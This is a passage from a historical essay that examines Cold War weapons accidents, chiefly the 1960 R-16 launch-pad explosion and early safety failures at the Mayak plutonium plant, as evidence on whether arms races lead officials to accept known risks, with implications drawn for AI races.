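# Accidents in rushed Cold War weapons programs as evidence that arms races raise accepted risk

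## The claim and the arms race behind it

In an arms race, rival states build up weapons because each fears that the other will gain an advantage. Critics often claim that such races lead government officials who think a rival is close behind to knowingly run risks they would refuse in calmer times. Four accidents in Cold War weapons programs serve as evidence for this claim: the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the waste explosion at the Soviet plutonium plant Mayak in 1957, the explosion of the Soviet R-16 missile on its launch pad in 1960, and the anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979.

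The claim matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because some officials now describe AI as a race between states. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that striving to be first risks a race to the bottom on safety. Miles Brundage, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), warns that rapid development is already driving corner-cutting. These warnings are partly forecasts, but the Cold War programs are a record of what governments did when they believed a rival was close.

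AI researchers disagree about what that record contains. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) mentions pathogens that escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories in a passage on how arms races press governments to take risks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) makes nearly the opposite use of Sverdlovsk, citing it as an accident at a facility under no significant competitive pressure, though it argues a chapter earlier that Cold War rivalry made both superpowers more willing to risk extinction. Deciding which use of Sverdlovsk is right requires looking at the details of the accident.

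### The four accidents

Castle Bravo tested a hydrogen bomb design meant to lead to weapons an aircraft could carry. The device exploded on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands with the energy of 15 megatons of TNT, though its designers had predicted five to six, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. Fallout, the radioactive particles that settle after a nuclear explosion, overexposed about 665 islanders, according to Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (2013). It also reached a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, one of whom died.

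Mayak, in the southern Urals, made plutonium for Soviet nuclear weapons. On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid radioactive waste there overheated and exploded after its cooling failed. The contamination drifted over farming villages, and the authorities moved roughly 10,000 people out of them over the next two years.

The Soviet Union wanted the R-16 to succeed its first intercontinental missile and be quicker to launch. On 24 October 1960, at the Baikonur test range, the second-stage engine ignited while crews were working around the fuelled rocket. The fire killed dozens of soldiers and engineers, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces.

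The Sverdlovsk laboratory worked on anthrax as a weapon. On 2 April 1979, spores escaped through a chimney that was missing its air filters. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that at least 80 people fell ill and at least 68 died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but the epidemiological study *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* found that most victims lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the facility.

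The people killed at Baikonur were part of the program, but the islanders, the Urals villagers and the residents of Sverdlovsk were outsiders who had no say in the programs that harmed them and were not told of the danger.

### The arms race from 1949 to 1972

The United States was the only nuclear power until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, made with plutonium from Mayak. American aircraft detected the radioactivity, and on 23 September the president announced the test in the *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949). The news came as a shock because many leading physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, had believed that the Soviet Union would need at least five years, and Truman had expected several decades, according to the Nuclear Museum. Discussion of a hydrogen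 bomb immediately intensified. A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off the fusion of hydrogen isotopes and can reach far larger yields.

On 31 January 1950, Truman directed the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to continue work on "the so-called hydrogen or superbomb", as reprinted in Defense & Aerospace Report's *President Truman Directs US to Develop Hydrogen Bomb* (2017). The meeting with his advisers lasted seven minutes. According to an account on the blog of Oxford University Press, he asked them, "What the hell are we waiting for?" Soviet leaders seem to have needed no more persuading than Truman did. An essay in The New York Review of Books finds no evidence that they hesitated over thermonuclear weapons.

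The United States tested its first thermonuclear device, Ivy Mike, in 1952. It used liquid fusion fuel and was far too bulky to serve as a bomb. On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union tested its own thermonuclear design. It yielded only about 400 kilotons, mostly from fission, but a bomber could carry it, which was not yet true of any hydrogen bomb the United States had tested. Brookings recounts that American scientists had been rushing to produce deliverable designs since Ivy Mike. The United States conducted the Bravo test less than seven months after the Soviet test.

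The contest then moved to missiles, which could cross between the continents in about half an hour and which neither side could shoot down. The Soviet Union flew its first intercontinental missile, the R-7, over a long range in August 1957 and used the same rocket to launch the satellite Sputnik that October. American policymakers came to fear a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* points out that this gap was a myth. The United States was ahead, but learned this only in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union was therefore the state trying to catch up when the R-16 exploded in 1960.

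President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program in 1969, and in 1972 both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union secretly kept building them on a large scale, according to the memoir of Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet program, as summarised in Medical Discovery News' *Death on a Breeze*. The Sverdlovsk leak happened seven years after the ban was signed, when the Soviet Union's main rival had already publicly given up biological weapons.

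### What counts as race-driven risk acceptance

Race-driven risk acceptance occurs when the people in charge choose to run a known risk because they think that waiting would help a rival. An accident in an arms-race program does not by itself meet this definition, because the risk may have been unrecognised, meaning that decision-makers did not know of it or had wrongly ruled it out.

A simple inequality makes the definition exact. Suppose that going ahead now, instead of waiting, adds a probability *p* of an accident, and that officials put the harm from it at *H*. Speed has some value to them even without a rival, because it pleases a superior or protects a budget; call this *V*. The rival adds a further value *R*, the worth of the lead that delay would hand over. Officials who weigh the matter go ahead when *pH* is smaller than *V* + *R*. Their choice is race-driven only if *pH* is also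 larger than *V*, since otherwise they would have gone ahead anyway:

*V* < *pH* < *V* + *R*

All four quantities stand for what the officials believed at the time. They need not have done the calculation. A note in the minutes that a test was dangerous but could not wait because of the Russians would express the same judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues give an extreme hypothetical in which leaders accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction because they see a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they hold back. In that case, *R* is so large that almost no danger outweighs it.

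Officials who were unaware of a danger can look as if they accepted it because of the race. If they wrongly put *p* near zero, they did not accept the risk, however terrible the result. But a rushed program may skip the study that would have revealed the danger. If nobody understood what the study was for, the race raised the actual risk but not the accepted risk. If officials did understand and skipped it to save time, they accepted the vaguer danger of not knowing what it would have found.

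In ordinary negligence, by contrast, people know of the danger in general and the precaution is easy, but someone fails to take it through carelessness, poor training or bad upkeep. Skipping a valve check, for example, gains a program no time on its rival. Deadlines also make people careless, so the same lapse might count as negligence or as an effect of the race, and we can tell which only from evidence about why it happened.

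The hardest case to detect is one in which the government would have taken the risk even without a rival, so that *pH* is smaller than *V* in the inequality. This can happen when officials set *H* very low because they give little weight to harm that falls on outsiders. If a state runs its civilian factories with the same disregard for workers and neighbours as its weapons plants, there is no sign that the arms race changed its standards.

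### The argument in six premises

The argument from the accidents to AI needs six premises. The first four are about an individual accident, and all four must hold for it to count as a case of race-driven risk acceptance. One such case would show that an arms race can raise the risk people accept. The fifth premise is that the cases reflect a general tendency, and the sixth is that this tendency applies to AI.

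1. Rivalry created urgency. The best support would be dated documents in which officials set or moved a deadline and gave the rival's progress as their reason. Documents that point to a holiday, a budget cycle or a quarrel between two design bureaus would count against it. The rival does not have to have been close, since urgency depends on belief. Roosevelt gave the atomic bomb top priority out of a false fear of what Hitler was doing, in the judgement of the essay in The New York Review of Books, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress for the project's lack of caution.

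2. Urgency changed particular decisions. A general mood of haste proves little. What would help is a plan or rule from before the deadline, together with a record that someone departed from it. The departure might take the form of schedule pressure, in which a deadline makes people skip, shorten or overlap steps they would otherwise complete, or of postponed safety work, which is protection left for later so that output can start or continue now. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from older disasters, has an example from outside the four cases: the US Navy cut safety-critical work from an overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* to get it back into service faster under Cold War operational pressure. Evidence that a program had always worked in the same way, hurried or not, would undermine the premise.

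3. Those decisions caused the accident. *Scorpion* also shows why this needs separate proof. The submarine sank in 1968 with all its crew, and the Navy's inquiry could not establish the cause, so the shortened overhaul may or may not have mattered. A technical investigation that traces the failure back to the omitted step would support the premise. It would fail if the accident would have happened on a relaxed schedule too, for instance because the error lay in physics that nobody had yet worked out.

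4. The people deciding knew the danger. Written warnings are good evidence if they date from before the accident and reached someone with the power to act on them. An engineer's private worry is not the knowledge of the minister who sets the date, and knowing that rockets sometimes explode is not knowing that this one has a faulty circuit. Some programs went as far as putting numbers on the danger. Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* describes a 1957 report from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, on what probability of an accidental nuclear explosion would be acceptable. A document of that kind proves that officials accepted a risk, though it does not prove that they would have set a stricter limit without the Soviet Union. Calculations that confidently and wrongly ruled the danger out would point to an unrecognised risk instead.

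5. The pattern holds beyond hand-picked cases. Writers remember these four programs because they ended in disaster. A fair test would also count the rushed programs that had no accident and the unhurried ones that did, and ask whether accidents, or documented decisions to run a danger, were more frequent under pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues list Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as disasters that happened with little competitive pressure. Nor does theory predict that every race has the same effect. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state that is behind cuts corners when it is highly hostile to the leader and close enough to have a chance; with milder hostility, or too far back, it holds off unless it catches up. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races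 are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a much better chance of victory. If these models are right, the historical pattern should be uneven, and a handful of cases could easily mislead in either direction.

6. The pattern carries over to state-run AI programs, meaning AI development that a government directs and funds, as distinct from private work it buys, regulates or encourages. Support would come from finding the same conditions in such a program: deadlines that follow a rival's progress, secrecy toward outsiders, and no stop authority, which is the power of a named person or body to halt work even against a superior's wishes. The premise would weaken if AI programs could find their mistakes cheaply before anyone came to harm, or if private companies did most of the dangerous work for commercial reasons. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) disputes that military AI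 competition is an arms race in the strict sense, but still expects the perception of one to make states cut corners on testing. CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) supplies a rival explanation: complex, opaque and novel technologies will produce accidents, and an AI accident might owe more to that complexity than to any official's decision to run a known danger.

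## Schedule pressure: the R-16 missile explosion of 1960

The R-7, the Soviet Union's only intercontinental missile in 1960, was a poor weapon. It burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils away, so it has to be loaded shortly before launch. A Baikonur veteran's history on the website of Kyiv Polytechnic Institute puts the preparation time at more than 20 hours. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, feared that an enemy could destroy the R-7 before it left the ground, according to passages from his memoirs in Time's *On Soviet Missile Development*. Mikhail Yangel designed the R-16 to avoid this weakness. Its propellants could be stored at ordinary temperatures, so a missile could stand fuelled for a few days in a crisis, as The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* explains. But they were corrosive and toxic, and the fuel and oxidiser ignited on contact.

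### How the launch date moved forward

Boris Chertok, a Soviet rocket designer whose memoir *Rockets and People* is one of the main sources on the accident, wrote that work on the R-16 was running ahead of schedule. According to his account, as summarised in Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), the first launch was planned for July 1961 until Marshal Nedelin decided to launch by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Encyclopedia Astronautica's *R-16* lists a government decree that scheduled flight tests to start in June 1961, which roughly agrees. By these dates, Nedelin's deadline was seven or eight months earlier than the original plan.

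The change may not have come suddenly, or from Nedelin alone. RussianSpaceWeb's *The R-16 intercontinental ballistic missile* mentions two further decrees on the missile, from May 1958 and May 1959, and either may have brought the tests forward. Konstantin Gerchik, the general in charge of the Baikonur range, recalled that in February 1960 the government approved a commission for the R-16 tests. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reports that another general, A. Matrenin, dated the approval to September. If Gerchik remembered correctly, officials may have expected a 1960 test well before the autumn rush.

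The date left little time for preparation, whoever chose it. Engineers did not test the engines of both stages until August 1960. According to Lorenzo von Matterhorn's *The Nedelin Catastrophe*, a rocketry forum post that draws heavily on Chertok, Yangel did not use a practice model. The crew that fuelled the missile in October was therefore doing so for the first time.

### From the factory to the fire

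In September, Yangel and the military inspectors let the first missile be delivered to Baikonur although many technical problems remained. It would have been easiest to stop while the missile was still at the factory. Chertok called the decision a fundamental error because they already knew of a serious fault. Membranes kept the propellants out of the engines until small explosive charges burst them, and this mechanism was unreliable. Each membrane worked only once, so nobody could test it in advance.

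The missile arrived on 26 September. Crews tested it from morning until late at night, and then factory workers made repairs. The State Commission, a temporary body of officials and designers chaired by Nedelin, supervised the tests and reviewed the results on 3 October. It could have asked for more time but set the launch for 23 October. The crews struggled with the new flight control system until 20 October, when they declared the indoor checks complete. They moved the missile to the pad the next morning.

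The crew fuelled the missile on 23 October. The rules then required everyone without an essential task to leave, but Nedelin, Yangel and about 150 other people stayed. Gerchik and Lieutenant Colonel Grigoryants, who directed the R-16 tests, should have cleared the pad, but according to RussianSpaceWeb, neither felt able to enforce the rule in front of their commander. The crew then found a propellant leak of 142 to 145 drops a minute. The technical managers could have halted the launch. Instead, they judged the leak acceptable as long as it stayed contained, and posted men from a chemical unit to control it.

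At about six that evening, the crew sent a command to burst the second stage's oxidiser-line membranes. Faults in the control panel caused the first stage's fuel-line membranes to burst instead. Testers had climbed into the tail of the missile to listen for the bursts because they had no instrument to detect them. They saw a flash beside one of the first-stage engines and smelled burnt powder. Explosive charges on that engine's valves had gone off without a command. A current distributor that fed power to the missile had also failed, and late that evening the crew found a bundle of wires with melted insulation and a short circuit.

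The burst membranes created another deadline, because the propellants could now reach seals that they would eat through. The crew had about two days to launch, or only 24 hours according to the veteran's history. They could have drained the tanks instead, but nobody had written a procedure for that, so they would have had to improvise. A drained missile would also have had to go back to the factory for new seals before it could fly.

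Gerchik claimed that his team at the range proposed draining the missile and removing it from the pad, and that the leadership refused. In Chertok's account, as Lorenzo von Matterhorn retells it, only Lieutenant Colonel S. D. Titov told the commission to drain the missile and send it back for modification, and nobody supported him. The two accounts may well describe the same proposal, since Titov headed a department at Gerchik's range. NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* also says that Nedelin refused workers' suggestion to drain and repair the missile. By some reports, he shouted that a nuclear war would leave no chance for such things. According to Chertok, he ordered repairs on the pad, saying, "The nation is waiting for us!" The commission moved the launch to the evening of 24 October. According to the veteran's history, its members knew that working on a fuelled missile with burst membranes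 carried the greater risk, but chose to do so anyway.

The deadline helps to explain that choice. On 23 October, the 7 November anniversary was fifteen days away, and preparing a second missile would have taken at least a month. With that delay, the program would have missed the anniversary, though it would still have been more than half a year ahead of the plan for the summer of 1961. The commission instead chose a repair that took one day. Managers who stop work lose only some slack if the delay fits before the deadline, but if it is longer they lose the whole target, and only repairs that fit into the remaining time still look possible to them, even dangerous ones.

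The next morning, the managers decided to carry on. They no longer trusted the control panel, so engineers arranged to burst the remaining membranes using separate power sources. General Andrei Sokolov, head of a military research institute, suggested that Nedelin move away from the missile. Nedelin, according to Chertok, called him a coward, and Sokolov left for Moscow.

The commission had a viewing terrace 800 metres from the pad. When the crew announced another 30-minute delay, Nedelin demanded a car to the pad to find out what was happening, and his subordinates followed him. Eyewitnesses remembered the Kremlin calling him at least twice that day to ask when the missile would fly. He sat on a chair 15 to 20 metres from the missile. By then the crews were running tests and launch preparations at the same time. According to one account, they were working without the only draft of the missile's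 electrical diagram, because the engineer who carried it could not get onto the pad.

The fatal step was resetting the sequencer, a switch that turned on the onboard systems one after another. A series of tests had left it in its post-launch position, and someone had to return it to zero. This would have been harmless on a missile without power, but the crew had already switched on the batteries of both stages, possibly because they worried about how they would work in the cold. The crew had also burst the membranes of the second stage, so only a single valve kept the propellants out of its engine. On its way back to zero, the sequencer sent the command that opened this valve, which the designers had intended as a backup for starting the engine in flight.

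Accounts differ on who ordered the reset. The veteran's history says that the commission decided at its last meeting that afternoon to return the sequencers to zero half an hour before launch, and overlooked that the batteries would be live by then. Sergei Khrushchev, the Soviet leader's son, writes in his memoirs that a witness in the command bunker overheard one person ask whether to move the switch to zero and another tell him to go ahead. Both accounts may be true if the bunker crew was carrying out the commission's decision.

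Andronik Iosifyan and a fellow engineer named Bogomolov joined Yangel for a cigarette away from the pad. Chertok writes that they meant to talk him into another delay. At 18:45, about half an hour before the planned launch, the second-stage engine ignited with an estimated 250 people around the missile. The flame burned through the tank of the first stage below, and a fireball up to 120 metres across covered the pad. Yangel and the two engineers survived because they had left the pad for the cigarette break.

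### The death toll and the inquiry

The acting commander of the range signed an official casualty list on 27 and 28 October. It named 74 people who had died on the pad, 57 of them military and 17 civilian, and 49 injured. Sixteen of the injured died over the following months, bringing the toll to 90. The bodies of two soldiers, found outside the perimeter after the list was submitted, brought it to 92. If the estimate of 250 people near the missile is right, roughly half of them escaped without recorded injury. The list contradicts Von Matterhorn's statement that all but a handful of them died.

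The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion* gives other estimates, from 60 to 150, and the veteran's history mentions a count of 126 alongside the official 74. The counts differ partly because they stop at different dates, and people went on dying in hospital for months. The fire had also burned most of the bodies beyond recognition. Secrecy explains the rest of the variation. The government announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash, and the list stayed in a classified party archive until the 1990s, so outsiders had to rely on rumours. One informant told the CIA that an aircraft factory had received an order for 60 or 70 aluminium caskets. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, spoke of 300 dead. The figure of 92 deserves more trust than any of these because it starts from a dated list of names.

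Khrushchev sent Leonid Brezhnev, who later led the Soviet Union, to investigate with a group of experts, and they arrived on the morning of 25 October. Their commission traced the fire to design shortcomings in the control system, which allowed the second-stage valve to open during preparations on the ground. Earlier tests had not revealed this. The commission concluded that the crew could have avoided the fire by resetting the sequencer before switching on the onboard power. It also found that the managers had been overconfident about the safety of a complex missile and had made decisions without thorough analysis. Brezhnev said that he did not intend to punish anyone, since the guilty had already been punished.

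The commission recommended further tests of the control system, a review of the launch sequence and better safety measures, but it also wanted the pad restored within 10 to 15 days so that testing could resume in November 1960. Its members included Dmitry Ustinov, who had commissioned a study of underground silos for the R-16 that spring, and Konstantin Rudnev, who headed the state committee for defence technology. They had little reason to ask whether the government had pushed the program too hard, though they were well qualified to find a faulty circuit.

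### Whose deadline it was

The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster* reports that Soviet readers first learned of the explosion in April 1989, when the magazine *Ogonyok* blamed it on the race to catch up with the Americans and on workers who flouted safety rules in their haste. The evidence that the race drove the missile's development is stronger than the evidence that it determined the launch date.

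Rivalry with the United States explains why the program existed and had priority. Smithsonian magazine describes the R-16 as an answer to the Atlas, an American intercontinental missile, and according to NOVA, Nedelin was under pressure to prove that the Soviet Union had such missiles ready for use. Khrushchev had added to that pressure by boasting at the United Nations that Soviet factories turned out rockets like sausages, which was untrue of intercontinental ones. The investigators' wish to test again in November also suggests a military motive. By the time workers could have repaired the pad, the anniversary would have been over or nearly so and could no longer explain the hurry.

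None of this required a launch by 7 November. The participants attribute the date to the anniversary, not to anything the Americans were about to do, and a single test flight would not have given the Soviet Union a usable weapon. Nedelin's reported outburst about nuclear war, which comes closest to a military reason, was a complaint that a weapon should not need such delicate handling. It did not concern what the Americans might gain if the test slipped by a month.

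Pressure from Khrushchev is plausible but hard to measure. He signed the list of commission members, and Nedelin reported to him every day, according to the veteran's history. The witnesses who remembered calls from the Kremlin thought Khrushchev might have been on the line but did not know. Even if Khrushchev asked when the missile would fly, that was not an order to repair it with full tanks, though an ambitious marshal might have taken it as one. Khrushchev's own testimony is of little help because his memoirs confuse the R-16 with the R-7 and, according to an article reproduced on Encyclopedia Astronautica, he gave no hint of any role he may have played.

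Nedelin and Yangel also had ambitions of their own and hoped to present Khrushchev with a successful launch for the holiday. Yangel was competing with Sergei Korolev, the designer of the R-7, who was developing another missile, the R-9, that still used liquid oxygen. Lorenzo von Matterhorn writes that the supporters of storable propellants wanted to show Korolev up. This was a race within one government, and it may even have contributed to the technical failure. Because of infighting among the designers, Yangel could not get Nikolai Pilyugin, who had built most of the important Soviet guidance systems. He had to turn to Boris Konoplev, a gifted but less systematic engineer, who died on the pad after his control system ignited the engine.

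Nobody at Baikonur had the authority to overrule Nedelin. He was a deputy minister of defence, commanded the missile forces, and chaired the commission that could have postponed the launch, with Yangel and Gerchik as his deputies. An officer who wanted to stop had to persuade Nedelin, who was in a hurry, and Titov and Sokolov both failed. After the accident, Sokolov took over as chairman. He made individuals personally responsible for technical problems and required thorough documentation of all work in the assembly building. The second missile reached the pad on 27 January 1961, but after several delays the crew did not launch it until 2 February. Competition with the Americans had not eased. Sokolov had seen what happened to his predecessor, but the delays still show that the program could wait when its chairman allowed it.

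Rank also explains the crowd around the missile better than haste does. Moving the spectators to the terrace would not have delayed the work, and by von Matterhorn's count about 150 of the 250 people had no work to do there. The United States was in the same race and also lost missiles on its launch sites. In December 1960 a Titan I exploded at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California without injuring anyone. The Space Review points out that the US Air Force restricted who could be near fuelled rockets.

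### How far to trust the witnesses

Much of this rests on memoirs, and each of the three best-known witnesses had an interest to protect. Gerchik was a first-hand witness who stood beside the missile when it exploded and was severely burned. But he was also the officer who had failed to clear the pad, and it helps his reputation that his team had proposed draining the tanks. Chertok was one of Korolev's deputies and relied on colleagues who had been there. His account of a needless rush and a badly designed control system reflects poorly on his employer's competitor. Sergei Khrushchev repeats a conversation that someone else overheard, and he says his father warned the investigators not to rush to judgment, which a loyal son might emphasise.

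Gerchik and Chertok, who had different loyalties, both report that someone proposed draining the missile and that the leadership refused, so the refusal is one of the better-attested facts of the case. Chertok's claim that Nedelin brought the launch forward by eight months is weaker, because the decree supports the original date but not his account of how it changed.

Their testimony also helps to separate the risk the managers accepted from the one they did not recognise. The managers knew that working beside a fuelled missile was dangerous. The rules called for draining the propellant before repairs, and Titov and Sokolov had warned Nedelin in person. The managers did not know that resetting the sequencer would start the engine, although they had a strong hint when the control system fired the wrong explosive charges only a day earlier. This unrecognised fault started the fire, but the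 number of people beside the missile depended on the risk the managers had accepted. Draining the missile on 23 October would have prevented this accident. The fault might still have caused another one later, though probably with fewer people nearby.

### What the haste could have gained

The R-16 first flew on 2 February 1961, more than three months after the explosion. The Space Review attributes the delay to the deaths of so many people who worked on the missile. The second stage lost control after 165 seconds, and the missile crashed north of Tomsk in Siberia. The veteran's history calls this flight a success, but the launch log published by RussianSpaceWeb clearly shows that it failed. The next three flights failed or fell well short of the target, and the first roughly normal one took place on 16 May. Of the 22 launches in the log for 1961, ten went normally or nearly so. The missile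 was in worse condition in October 1960, so a launch then would probably have failed too, and Khrushchev would not have received the successful launch intended as his present.

The best argument for haste is that an earlier first flight, even a failed one, would have shown engineers what to fix and so led to earlier deployment. The R-16 went on duty on 1 November 1961, nine months after its first flight. At the same pace, a first flight on 24 October 1960 would have put it into service in late July 1961. Draining the missile and launching another one a month later would have moved that to late August, or somewhat later if the factory had needed more time. Repairing the missile on the pad could therefore have gained the Soviet Union a month or a little more. The explosion delayed the first flight by over three months, and even then the R-16 flew four or five months before the date in the original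 plan.

In the inequality introduced earlier, the rival's contribution to the stakes, *R*, was the value to Soviet officials of having the R-16 about a month sooner. They may have rated that month highly, since the R-7 was their only intercontinental missile. But the anniversary, Nedelin's standing with Khrushchev and Yangel's contest with Korolev all belong to *V*, the value of speed without a foreign rival. These motives could have been enough to make Nedelin refuse to drain the missile, and the statements attributed to him fit them at least as well as they fit rivalry with the Americans. There is strong evidence that a deadline led officials to accept a known danger, but much weaker evidence that they accepted it because of the Americans. The weaker evidence consists mainly of the Soviet Union's reasons for wanting the missile at all.

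## Postponed safety work: the Mayak plutonium plant and the 1957 explosion

The results of haste took years to appear at the Mayak plutonium plant, whereas at Baikonur people died within a day of the decision to repair the missile without draining it. Mayak's managers began production before they had a way to treat the radioactive waste, adequate protection for the workers, or instruments to measure what the plant released. They postponed this work so that the Soviet Union could have a bomb sooner, and had not finished it when a waste tank exploded in 1957.

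*Where Radiobiology Began in Russia* (Kosenko, 2010) describes these choices in detail. Mira Kosenko is a physician who treated villagers exposed to the plant's radiation, but for decisions inside the plant she relies on participants' memoirs and on histories that Russian authors wrote after the government declassified part of the record in the 1990s.

### The rush to the first bomb

A plutonium plant works in stages. A reactor irradiates slugs of uranium, turning a little of it into plutonium. A chemical plant dissolves the slugs and extracts the plutonium, leaving a highly radioactive liquid. Another plant turns the plutonium into metal for bombs.

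Construction at Mayak began at the end of 1945, a few months after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Stalin instructed the agency in charge, the First Main Directorate, to produce atomic bombs in 1948. Workers began digging the first reactor's foundations with picks and shovels, before the site had roads or housing. Most of the workers were soldiers and prisoners, and the workforce numbered 42,000 by October 1947. The reactor started up on 19 June 1948. The chemical plant produced its first plutonium concentrate in February 1949, and by August the metal plant had made it into weapons-grade plutonium, according to Standring, Dowdall and Strand (2009), in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb at the end of that month.

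Rivalry almost certainly created the urgency. Kate Brown, a historian at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, writes that the plant's operators rushed to make the first bomb cores to end the American nuclear monopoly. The foreword to Kosenko's report also mentions considerable pressure from above to catch up with the United States, and links it to breaches of a safety rule. Slugs are most dangerous just after they leave the reactor, because many of their radioactive substances decay within days or weeks. The production process therefore required the plant to store them for more than 20 days before dissolving them. The managers were in such a hurry for plutonium that they did not always wait, and the chemical workers received higher doses as a result.

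A day after the reactor started, several uranium slugs fused to the graphite around them, and workers had to bore them out by hand. When the same thing happened a month later, the Directorate refused to let the plant shut the reactor down for repairs. By 20 January 1949, the aluminium tubes that held the slugs had corroded so badly that the reactor could not keep running. It contained all the uranium the program had accumulated by start-up, including defective slugs. The program's leaders, among them Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw it for Stalin, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov, decided to save the uranium. Workers pulled out 39,000 slugs and sorted them by hand for reuse. All the men employed at the site took part, as did thousands of prisoners.

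Kosenko describes the overexposure of these workers as what it took to save the plutonium. Kurchatov and his colleagues accepted a danger that they knew could kill, but they underestimated it. After testing an experimental reactor in December 1946, Kurchatov had reported that laboratory animals exposed to it died even when it ran at low power. But according to specialists whom Kosenko cites, the leaders did not know how radioactive the slugs would be after five months in the Mayak reactor. Kurchatov sat among the slugs one night, inspecting them through a magnifying glass, until someone discovered how strong the radiation was. Yefim Slavsky, then the chief engineer, later wrote that Kurchatov could have died if he had stayed until the sorting was finished.

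This decision fits the definition of race-driven risk acceptance better than anything that happened at Baikonur. Giving up the uranium would presumably have meant waiting for the country to produce another load, which would have prolonged the American monopoly. The wish to end that monopoly explains the hurry better than any anniversary or quarrel between designers.

### Radiation doses in the first years

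Older records give radiation doses in roentgens and newer ones in sieverts. For gamma rays from outside the body, 100 roentgens correspond to roughly one sievert, which can cause radiation sickness if received all at once. In the plant's first years, its annual limit for normal work was 15 roentgens, or about 0.15 sieverts. It later lowered the limit to 5 roentgens.

The workers' actual doses were well above this. *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers*, one of several health studies of former Mayak employees, finds that annual gamma doses were highest between 1948 and 1953. The average was 0.3 sieverts in 1951, about twice the original limit, and fell sharply over the next decade. Over their whole employment, 17 percent of the workers in the study accumulated more than one sievert from gamma rays, while 35 percent received less than 0.1 sieverts. *Correction of confidence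 intervals in excess relative risk models* reports that the workers' average total dose was higher than the average dose of the Japanese survivors in the main long-term study of the atomic bombings.

Managers could see these doses because workers wore film badges, which darken when exposed to radiation, from the time the plant started up, according to *Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers*. Anatoly Nikiforov, a former worker, recalled that the plant sent conscripts to mop up radioactive spills with rags and buckets for 10 to 20 minutes at a time. A soldier could receive 5 roentgens on each entry and 45 in three months, and then a fresh team replaced him. If Nikiforov remembered correctly, the managers knew enough about the danger to restrict each soldier's exposure, but still allowed three times the annual limit in three months.

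Film badges did not register the plutonium that workers inhaled as fine particles. The plant began to monitor this exposure only in the 1960s, and introduced the tests gradually. *Radiation Risks of Leukemia, Lymphoma and Multiple Myeloma Incidence* reports that systematic urine tests for plutonium did not start until the early 1970s. As a result, estimates of the plutonium dose exist for only 38 percent of the 16,995 workers at the chemical and metal plants. The plant postponed this safety work, and the measurements it missed in the most dangerous years cannot be recovered.

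Here the managers had a better claim to ignorance. One employee remembered a workshop where people sat on plywood-covered containers without knowing they held plutonium concentrate. Gladyshev, who directed the chemical plant, attributed the early lapses in its design to ignorance, since nobody in the country had done such work before. *Correction of confidence intervals* likewise attributes the high exposures to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials. Ignorance is a fair explanation for some of the plutonium inhaled in 1949, but not for the gamma doses, which the plant measured against a limit it had set itself.

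The injuries were severe, though their number is uncertain. *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* counts 43 cases of acute radiation sickness in a cohort of 22,377 workers. Others fell ill from doses spread over months. Alexandr Aliev, a young worker at the chemical plant, received 668 roentgens in half a year and died less than three years after he was hired. His doctor called him a victim of "the inhuman arms race". Cohort studies of Mayak workers follow people employed at the main plants, so they probably miss most of the prisoners and conscripts, who often did the most dangerous jobs. Kosenko writes that nothing is known about what happened to the prisoners.

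### Waste in the Techa River

While the plant was still at the design stage, engineers looked for ways to reduce and store its liquid waste, but they had neither the time nor the resources to find a good one. A treatment system was still undergoing laboratory tests when production began in 1949. The most radioactive waste was to go into steel tanks. For the rest, the planners adopted a "temporary" solution, which was to discharge it into the Techa, a small river that flows past the site, at no more than 10 curies a day. (A curie is the amount of radioactive material in which 37 billion atoms decay each second.)

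Within weeks, the plant was putting about 4,300 curies a day into the river, more than 400 times the limit. The outlet had no flow meters, and there were no instruments to measure the radioactivity of the waste. Officials excused this by citing the need for secrecy. The government then demanded a drastic increase in plutonium production, and by 1950 the tanks were overflowing. Unofficial releases of their contents reached 100,000 curies a day. The plant cannot have sustained that rate for long, because Kosenko puts the total discharge at almost 3 million curies.

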